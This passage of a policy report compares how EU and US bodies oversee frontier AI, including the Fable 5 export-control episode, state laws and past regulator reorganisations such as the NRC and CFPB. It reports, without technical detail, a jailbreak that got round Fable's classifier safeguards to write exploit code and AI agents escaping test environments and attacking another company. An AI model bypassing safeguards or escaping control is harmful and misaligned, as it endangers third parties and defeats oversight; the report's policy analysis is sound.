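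The Act's text offers some support to both sides. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company has plainly reached the real world. But the Act describes real-world testing as something a developer does deliberately, to collect data on how a system performs its intended purpose, which doesn't fit an accidental escape well.

The Commission might avoid part of this dispute by focusing on the developer's preparations. Sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case would then depend on whether the developer should have foreseen that its agent might escape and whether it took reasonable precautions. The Commission would still have to show that the duty to assess risk applied before release.

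Remedies are also a problem. Taking a model off the market achieves nothing if it was never released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators spell out what they could require instead, such as limits on internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem.

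### Too few people to check the answers

The Office had about 125 staff in 2025. In June 2026 it had 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. On 31 July the Commission announced 38 more staff to monitor AI companies. But in late September the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Either the new staff went to other units or many of them had not started.

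Commission rules slow hiring. Most of the Office's specialists are contract staff, who normally must be EU citizens, a requirement that excludes many people with experience at American and British laboratories. Basic pay for graduate contract staff has started at roughly €4,000 a month before allowances, far below what AI companies offer. The UK institute avoided many such limits by setting its own terms.

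Senior posts have also been hard to fill. The Commission's original plan for the Office included a lead scientific adviser, but the post stayed empty for a long time. Mätzler reports that the Office has now appointed an adviser to support model testing and evaluation.

The scientific panel partly makes up for the shortage. It has 60 members on renewable two-year terms, including Americans, Canadians and Australians, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Most have jobs at universities, so they can suggest good questions but can't replace full-time evaluators. Before appointing an outside expert to evaluate a model, the Commission must consider whether that person had a contract with an AI developer in the past year. That lowers the risk of regulatory capture but also rules out some of the people who know the models best.

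The shortage matters most when the Office has to check a developer's answer. If the developer of the escaped agent wrote that it had fixed its test environment, someone at the Office would have to judge whether the fix worked. Uuk describes an open letter in which researchers and campaign groups warned that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check. The think tank Pour Demain, which helped write the letter, had earlier recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph.

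The Office is still working out how to conduct some evaluations. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of the most advanced models, which presumably means that evaluators work inside the company developing the model.

### A bank's lending software

The July 2026 amending law postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The bank in the example will then need trained staff to oversee the software and assess its effect on fundamental rights. The software's developer will have to show that the training data were suitable.

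The Act normally gives enforcement to the national authority that already supervises a bank. It also treats some of the bank's existing internal controls as meeting the new duties on quality management and monitoring.

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks, many of which use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The ECB must approve those models, and in July 2025 it added a section on machine learning to its guide for banks. The AI Act's preamble excludes banks' capital models from the high-risk category, so the two systems of supervision might seem separate.

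Under banking law, a bank is expected to use the same ratings for its capital and its lending, so that it can't keep an optimistic model for its supervisor and a realistic one for its loan officers. The same model can therefore be classed as high-risk when it helps decide on a loan but not when it helps calculate capital.

Suppose a bank's credit model gives lower ratings to part-time workers, most of whom are women. A national authority applying the AI Act might want the bank to stop using part-time work as a factor. The ECB might find that dropping it makes the model worse at predicting defaults, and a large enough change would need the ECB's permission. The Act requires national authorities to pass the ECB any findings relevant to its work but has no rule on whose view should prevail.

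The European Banking Authority, which helps to write the EU's banking rules, compared the two sets of law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions in the texts. But such conflicts would arise over particular models, and none can show up in enforcement before December 2027.

If the fault lay in the general-purpose model, the national authority would have to turn to the Office, which could act only if the developer had broken its own duties. A model that misreads part-time workers' payslips might be unsuitable for lending even if its developer had met all its duties. The bank might then have to stop using it.

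### Tumour software under two laws

The AI Act has two lists of products that were already regulated when it passed. The Act's high-risk duties apply to products on the first list, such as medical devices, alongside the older law. For products on the second list, such as cars and aircraft, the duties apply only after lawmakers write them into the older law.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to the second list as part of a wider revision of device law. Manufacturers had complained that they would have to prove the same things twice. The July 2026 amending law did not move the devices, but it postponed the duties to August 2028.

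Device law covers whether the tumour software is safe and clinically effective. The AI Act will add requirements on training data, automatic record-keeping and human oversight. The manufacturer can cover both laws in one set of documents, and the same assessor can check both before sale. In US clearance, by contrast, one agency applies one law. After sale, the authority that supervises medical devices will normally enforce the AI Act too, although a member state can choose another.

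The Act divides incident reports more sharply. If the software misses a tumour and a patient suffers serious harm, the manufacturer reports it under device law. It reports under the AI Act only if the incident breaches laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. This avoids duplicate reports, but a manufacturer could easily miss a breach of rights, because a single missed tumour looks like a medical error. Only someone who compares many cases would notice that the software misses more tumours in women than in men.

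The delay leaves a two-year gap between the two halves of the Act. The Office can already question the developer of the underlying model, but the manufacturer has no high-risk duties yet. If the model is causing the missed tumours, device authorities will have to find that out using the powers they had before the Act.

### A department of the Commission

The AI Office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. It has no separate legal identity, and the Commission, led by politically appointed commissioners, formally imposes the fines. This arrangement helps in some ways, because the Commission has decades of experience investigating large companies under competition law, and a single central enforcer avoids the uneven enforcement by 27 national authorities that has slowed cases under EU data protection law.

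It also exposes the Office to political pressure. Large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump, as McNeil notes, so a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could become part of a trade dispute. The New York Times reported in September that the commissioners had not decided whether to step up AI regulation, because doing so could cause economic and geopolitical harm. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk.

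The Office also promotes European AI, for example by inviting companies to present their products to a network of innovation centres. Its staff may therefore have to supervise a European developer that their colleagues are trying to help.

In March 2026 the legal scholar Georgios Pavlidis proposed a full European AI agency. The EU already has separate agencies for medicines, aviation safety and financial markets, each with its own management board. A similar AI agency could set its own priorities and would be less exposed to shifts in the commissioners' views. It could still face the staffing problem, since EU agencies generally follow the same employment rules as the Commission.

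Court of Justice rulings limit how much discretion EU legislators can give an agency, so the Commission might keep the final decision on the largest penalties. But the EU's financial markets agency already supervises credit rating agencies and fines them directly, which suggests that an AI agency could have similar powers if the law defined them precisely enough.

A new agency would take years to set up. The Commission proposed an anti-money-laundering agency in July 2021, but it began work only in 2025 and will not supervise any financial company directly until 2028.

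## The United States: voluntary model testing, export controls and proposed regulators

No federal body in the United States can both test frontier models and order changes to them, as the EU AI Office can. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the government but can't block them or fine their developers. When officials wanted two models withdrawn in June 2026, they used export law, which the government had mainly applied to goods, software and technical data sent abroad.

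### A testing centre in the standards agency

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement standards. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the same week Britain announced its own institute. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of that year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested a model from each company and published the results.

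In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, to assess foreign models, and to act as the industry's main contact in government. That September CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

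The centre has since stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The report also found that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. The centre's annual budget is about an eighth of the UK institute's.

Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns as director and removed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the head of the standards agency would run the centre as acting director, and in November it still had no permanent director.

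By then the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more money and attention. The centre can't compel anyone, so it needs somebody powerful to act on its results. But while those results stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has softened them.

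No statute protects the centre, so the administration was able to rename it twice without asking Congress. In June a House committee approved a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### From release to shutdown in three days

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) noted.

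A week later, Anthropic released two versions of one new model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems, and Fable 5 went to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable relied partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. The company set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

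According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers helped the company attack these safeguards for thousands of hours in total before release, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved the release.

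Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a narrower way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a different account of how the contact began, citing a person who said that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

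The next morning Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff and others met to discuss Fable. Officials then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei replied that the bypass was too specific to justify withdrawing it.

The two sides disagree about what happened in those hours. A White House official said the administration had spent them "begging" Anthropic to cooperate, according to Bracy in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to the company told Fox Business, for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), that officials first called without giving details and demanded that the company take Fable down within 90 minutes. The source also said the company never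 refused to fix anything.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national, including US residents and Anthropic employees, could use either model, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### What the Amazon findings proved

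In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, but he didn't explain how. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a suspicion that a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

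Anthropic describes a much smaller problem. It says Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the exploit, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

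If that is right, withdrawing Fable took no capability away from an attacker who could use one of the other models. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts made a similar argument in an open letter and added that the order had taken good tools away from people who defend computer systems. CyberScoop also reported that experts doubted that anyone had unlocked a dangerous new ability.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but other researchers can repeat its comparison if they have the same code. The administration has not published the evidence for its more alarming account of the flaw. The comparison shows that weaker models could do the tasks in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show whether the bypass would also work on harder tasks. An official could reasonably have asked about that.

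CAISI exists to answer this kind of question, but its part in the decision is unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to CAISI. No public document shows that CAISI examined Amazon's findings before Lutnick signed the letter. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the findings had been "run past" the National Security Agency.

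CAISI's documented role came afterwards, when its researchers tested Fable's original safeguards and an improved version. Anthropic reports that the researchers considered both sets of safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that the White House had found inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account, and CAISI no longer publishes its reports.

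### The fix and the end of the controls

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained offline. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

The administration lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a Commerce Department review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to supply computing power for government research.

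The order therefore produced a correction in 18 days, while many of the FDA's recalls of AI devices stay open for years. But Anthropic might have made the same change without an order. The administration's best answer is that it asked first and the company argued instead of making the change.

### Who decided and what appeal existed

Lutnick signed the letter, but Bessent and White House officials had led the talks. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications. Kessler said that no such review took place here and that the rules for this type of letter didn't require one.

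Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, six days after his letter, to ask for information that had not been made public. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked who had evaluated the model, whether the department had measured other models against the same standard, what would persuade it to lift the controls, and who would make that decision. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets out for new technologies.

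Anthropic had few ways to contest the order. Export regulations allow an appeal to the under secretary in charge of the bureau, but that was Kessler, who had joined some of the calls on 12 June and would have had to overrule his own boss. The 2018 Act also rules out the ordinary form of court review for agency decisions, so a challenger's main options are to argue that the department exceeded its legal authority or violated the constitution. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on the first ground on 23 June, but the administration lifted the controls a week later as a result of negotiations with Anthropic.

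By comparison, the European Commission must let a developer reply before fining it. The Commission can act faster in an emergency, so speed alone doesn't distinguish the two systems. But the AI Act sets out developers' obligations in advance, whereas Lutnick didn't tell Anthropic in his letter what it had done wrong or how to fix it.

The secrecy also made it hard to rule out that officials issued the order because of a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the administration had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted speculation that officials were singling the company out. Nobody has shown that the earlier dispute caused the order. Published criteria, applied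 to every developer, would have made the suspicion easier to test.

In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

### An export rule applied to a chatbot

The Commerce Department often sends a company a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter, saying that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. According to Just Security, many of these letters have dealt with semiconductors for specific buyers in China. A chip has a buyer and a destination, so officials can judge whether that buyer is likely to pass it to the Chinese military.

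Fable stayed on its servers, and users typed requests and received text in return. It is uncertain whether that counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the export control bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that its drafters think the bureau lacks that authority now.

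The department could rely on the concept of a "deemed export". If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats this as an export to China. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who chats with Fable never sees its code or weights, so the company has released neither.

The essay also considers the government's likely reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is a real problem, and Anthropic has complained about it. However, the regulations don't treat sharing ordinary compiled software with a foreigner as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it, so it would be odd to treat a chatbot's answers more strictly.

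The order was also much broader than its stated reason. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign national, but the military intelligence rule he cited applies only to a defined set of countries.

Nationality is a poor measure of danger. The letter's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable but required a Canadian engineer at Anthropic to get a licence to use the model she was trying to fix. The order stopped American criminals only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A company with better identity checks could have complied and still left the supposed flaw open to anyone with a US passport.

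Export law gave the government a fast way to act when it had no other obvious one, but it doesn't set a safety standard or impose a general duty to submit models for testing. Still, the order may have made companies less free to opt out of the voluntary scheme. Mayer Brown reports that in June another developer released its next models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order.

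### The September accord

After the agent incidents of July and further reports of AI systems escaping control, Trump again turned to voluntary commitments. On 29 September he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News. In November, ABC found that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

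The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so auditors hired by the December deadline may have to wait a month for standards to audit against.

The accord borrows some parts of bank supervision, which also relies on companies to check themselves. The safety team could resemble a bank's validators, and the auditor could tell the board whether that team is independent and competent. But bank examiners can read the validators' reports and act on unsafe practices. Under a voluntary accord, a company that hires a weak auditor, or ignores a good one, faces no legal penalty for breaking its promise. New York City's hiring law shows a further danger, since employers choose their own auditors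 and the city's checks missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found.

### Three bills in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer. None is law. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

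Congress would therefore be giving new powers to the department that sent the June letter. A regulator there could work closely with CAISI's testers and would have a clearer legal basis than export law provides. But it would also answer to a politically appointed secretary, so a lot would depend on whether the law required it to publish its reasons and gave developers a workable appeal.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, much as the FDA must approve a high-risk medical device before sale. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have known whom to ask about releasing Fable and could have pointed to a formal approval when officials changed their minds. But the Fable case also suggests that approval would not catch every flaw, since testers had already spent thousands of hours on the model and outsiders still found a new bypass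 within two days. An approval requirement would also need a fair way to deal with flaws that appear later.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act includes the power to block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards. This gives the regulator more discretion, which is useful in a field that changes every few months. But developers might have to guess what is allowed, as Anthropic had to in June.

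The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could see how developers train and test their models, whereas CAISI relies on the access companies choose to give. The government could also limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities. Most of the measures would start after 18 months, long enough for a leading developer to replace its models several times.

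The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an agent left its test environment and damaged another company's computers, that company could claim against the developer under this rule. Today it would probably have to sue for negligence and show that the developer had taken too little care, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

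### California's emergency office and New York's financial regulator

Two states have passed laws on frontier models and assigned oversight to existing agencies. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties and must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

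Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Larger developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The office can't issue fines. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties in court, up to $1 million per violation.

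An emergency office is a sensible place to send a warning that people may die, but it has little experience judging whether a developer's account of its model is accurate. The law also defines an incident narrowly. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody, such as the one Amazon found in Fable, would generally not qualify. Loss of control over a model might not qualify either if nobody was injured, unless the model had deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

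New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it closer to California's law. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. Neither state's law gives its agency a power like the one Lutnick used against Fable.

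The RAISE Act creates an office for frontier AI inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can make rules and must report on AI risks each year. This design places a dedicated AI body inside an existing regulator that has some relevant experience. Since 2017, the department has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it already knows how companies interpret such a deadline and what they tend to leave out of their reports.

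Both states have an easier task than New York City's consumer agency had with hiring software. That agency didn't know which of thousands of employers were using the tools, while only a few well-known companies train models this large. The state agencies can identify whom to question, but they still need staff who can tell whether the answers are true.

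## Nuclear power, offshore drilling and consumer finance: what happened when regulators were split or newly created

The oldest dedicated AI bodies date from 2023, so nobody can say yet how they will perform over decades. Three American reorganisations have longer records. In 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety from an agency that also promoted nuclear power. The Interior Department broke up its offshore oil agency after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. In 2011 a new bureau took over consumer protection from several bank regulators.

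### Why an agency with two jobs may neglect one

Suppose an agency collects royalties on offshore oil and also inspects the rigs. An inspector wants to shut a rig for a week to test a safety valve. The agency can calculate exactly how much royalty income it would lose, but it would never know whether the test had prevented an accident.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, explains why such an agency will tend to favour the royalties. Congress can't watch everything an agency does, so it rewards or punishes the agency, mainly through budgets and hearings, for the results it can measure. The agency then works harder on goals that are easy to measure and neglects the others, especially when they interfere with the measurable ones. Biber stresses that this can happen even if no company has influenced the officials and they want exactly what Congress wants.

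Some statistical evidence supports this. Carrigan's *Structured to Fail?* (2012) used the White House budget office's ratings of federal programmes and found that regulators that also did other kinds of work performed worse. His *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) found that agencies with more programmes also did worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. These are associations, which could arise because governments give the most jobs to agencies whose work is already difficult.

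Splitting the agency removes the conflict but can make it harder for staff to share information. Officials who lease the seabed to an oil company should know what the inspectors think of that company, and they may not hear it from a separate agency. Carrigan found that one agency can do better than two when the jobs need close coordination.

Biber also describes the option of giving a second agency a say in the first one's decisions. The second agency might only comment, or it might be able to block a decision, as the US Fish and Wildlife Service can when a federal project threatens an endangered species. Blocking powers are harder to ignore than comments but can lead to more lawsuits.

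A second agency can also catch faults that the first misses. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap" (1969) that duplication can make government more reliable, much as a second set of brakes makes a car safer. Suppose two agencies each miss 20 of every 100 dangerous faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, about four faults will get past both. But if each agency checks less carefully because it expects the other to look, and misses 50, about 25 will get past both, more than the 20 that one careful agency would miss. The legal scholars Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi accepted in "Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space" (2012) that overlap can cause waste and gaps, but thought agencies could often manage it without merging, through written agreements, duties to consult and joint rules.

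The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often end up with regulation that benefits them, a problem known as regulatory capture, since a company has far more at stake in a rule than the average voter. A regulator with only one industry may be easier to capture because its staff deal with the same companies every day and may hope to work for them later. An agency that covers many industries is more likely to hear from companies that disagree with each other, though it may know less about each industry.

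### Nuclear power after the 1975 split

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to regulate their safety. By the early 1970s critics thought the commission was too lenient. In tests on a small model reactor, most of the emergency cooling water never reached the core, and some of the commission's own experts testified that they doubted its safety rules. Congress split the agency in 1974. The following January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation, and a new energy research agency took over developing nuclear power.

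On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from a reactor. A light in the control room suggested the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Later studies found little or no effect on public health.

President Jimmy Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October. It found that the NRC was so busy licensing plants that it had not put safety first. One of the NRC's own commissioners said the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The inquiry also criticised how the NRC handled faults that affected several plants. Once staff labelled a fault "generic", they could license an individual plant without resolving it.

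The NRC had also missed a warning from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the same kind of valve stuck open in September 1977 and the operators made the same mistake with the emergency water. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, so it suffered no serious damage. The NRC and the manufacturer both investigated. Landau hoped this kind of overlap would catch errors, but it failed here because neither organisation told other plants what their operators should do.

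A separate inquiry for the NRC, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, was just as critical. Devanney's *TMI Lessons* quotes its warning that without basic changes in the industry and its regulation "it could happen again".

The accident shows that removing an agency's duty to promote an industry does not by itself make the agency a good safety regulator. Biber's theory suggests one reason, which is that the NRC still had to license new plants as well as look for problems in existing ones, and licences are easier to count. The NRC had also inherited its staff, rules and many half-built plants from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had approved construction of the damaged reactor in 1969. But the NRC itself let the reactor start operating in 1978.

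The NRC improved after the accident. It stationed inspectors permanently at every plant, set up an office to study operating problems and required better training. The industry also created its own organisation to inspect plants and compare them. No American commercial reactor has had a comparable accident since. It is hard to tell how much the NRC contributed to this, because the companies had also learned that they could lose a reactor in a single accident.

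The NRC came close to another failure at Davis-Besse. In 2001 it wanted some plants to check for cracks by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a lining roughly a centimetre thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the company's costs had strongly influenced the delay. By then the NRC had gone 27 years without any duty to promote nuclear power, so the old conflict of missions can't easily explain the decision. Capture is more plausible, though officials might also have misjudged the danger.

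Politicians have since brought back some of the pressure that the 1974 law tried to remove. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. It is much easier to check whether the NRC meets that deadline than whether its reviewers were thorough.

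### Offshore drilling before and after Deepwater Horizon

The Minerals Management Service, which the Interior Department set up in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated drilling safety. Investigators had found poor management, ethical lapses and conflicts of interest there well before 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reorganization of the Minerals Management Service*.

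On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed eleven people and led to the largest marine oil spill in US history. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have warned them that the well was not sealed. The Minerals Management Service's rules did not require the test or explain how to carry it out.

A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the agency. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over revenue collection in October 2010. A year later the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety. BOEM says the split was meant to give engineers and inspectors more independence, more control of their budgets, and leaders who could concentrate on safety.

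Carrigan doubts that the agency's mixed duties explain as much as Salazar believed. Its revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and its offshore staff mainly in Louisiana, so the two groups were already fairly separate. He adds that politicians and the public also wanted more drilling. If so, a separate safety bureau would have faced much of the same pressure.

The GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the results twice. In July 2012 it reported that the reorganisation was complete but that Interior lacked some of the data it needed and couldn't properly gauge risk, according to Government Executive (2012). GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) was more critical of BSEE. More than four years after it opened, the bureau was still investigating accidents under procedures from before the disaster. It had no written criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine, so similar violations could lead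 to different penalties. It had hired a consultant in 2013 to develop enforcement tools but had not used them.

BSEE had also undone one of its own reforms. In 2011 it had made environmental staff in the regions answer to a chief at headquarters, so that regional managers couldn't push environmental concerns aside. In February 2015 it put those staff back under the regional directors. The GAO found no explanation for this in the bureau's planning documents.

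Petroleum News reported Interior's reply that it was moving towards national programmes directed from headquarters, which would help to correct the faults. The GAO judged procedures and did not measure whether drilling had become safer. Interior had tightened its technical rules in the meantime, so safety may have improved despite the bureau's poor management. But even as a separate body with a clear mission, the bureau had not written the procedures it needed.

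The split between leasing and safety lasted less than 15 years. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the two bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration. His order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, kept revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest. He argued that the two bureaus had duplicate managers and computer systems, and that reviews of the disaster had mainly blamed the companies rather than the old agency's structure.

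Companies caused the accident, but a safety regulator exists to catch company failures. The GAO noted that Interior's own review board found in 2010 that the department may have put oil and gas development ahead of environmental protection. The argument about duplication is stronger, since the same companies deal with both leasing officials and inspectors. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators of the old agency warned that the merger could weaken oversight. Burgum's order requires a report on safety and inspections within a year, so there is little evidence yet either way.

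Salazar and Burgum both made their changes by departmental order. Undoing the NRC's separation from nuclear promotion would take an act of Congress.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Before 2011, several agencies shared responsibility for protecting customers of American banks and lenders. Most were bank supervisors whose main job was to keep banks solvent. That job could conflict with protecting customers in the short term, because a mortgage with hidden fees harms the borrower but raises the bank's profits. From 1994, the Federal Reserve could ban abusive mortgage practices by all lenders, but it did not adopt broad rules until July 2008, after the housing market had collapsed.

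Lenders could also choose between regulators. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, switched its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the institutions it supervised. A strict regulator therefore risked losing a bank and the fees it paid.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 moved most of these duties to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which opened in July 2011. The bureau had one main goal, protecting consumers, and it covered large banks as well as nonbank lenders such as payday loan companies. Congress put it inside the Federal Reserve but gave it its own director and a share of the Federal Reserve's money, so that it would not have to ask Congress for funds every year.

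By its own count, the CFPB had obtained about $21 billion for consumers by early 2025 through refunds, cancelled debts and other relief. The old regulators would probably have obtained much less if consumer protection had remained a neglected side duty, although nobody can know what they would have done after the crisis. Critics had feared that the bureau would make it harder to borrow. "Does CFPB Oversight Crimp Credit?" (2018), by Andreas Fuster, Matthew Plosser and James Vickery, compared banks above and below the $10 billion in assets at which the bureau begins to supervise them, and found little sign that its oversight reduced total mortgage lending.

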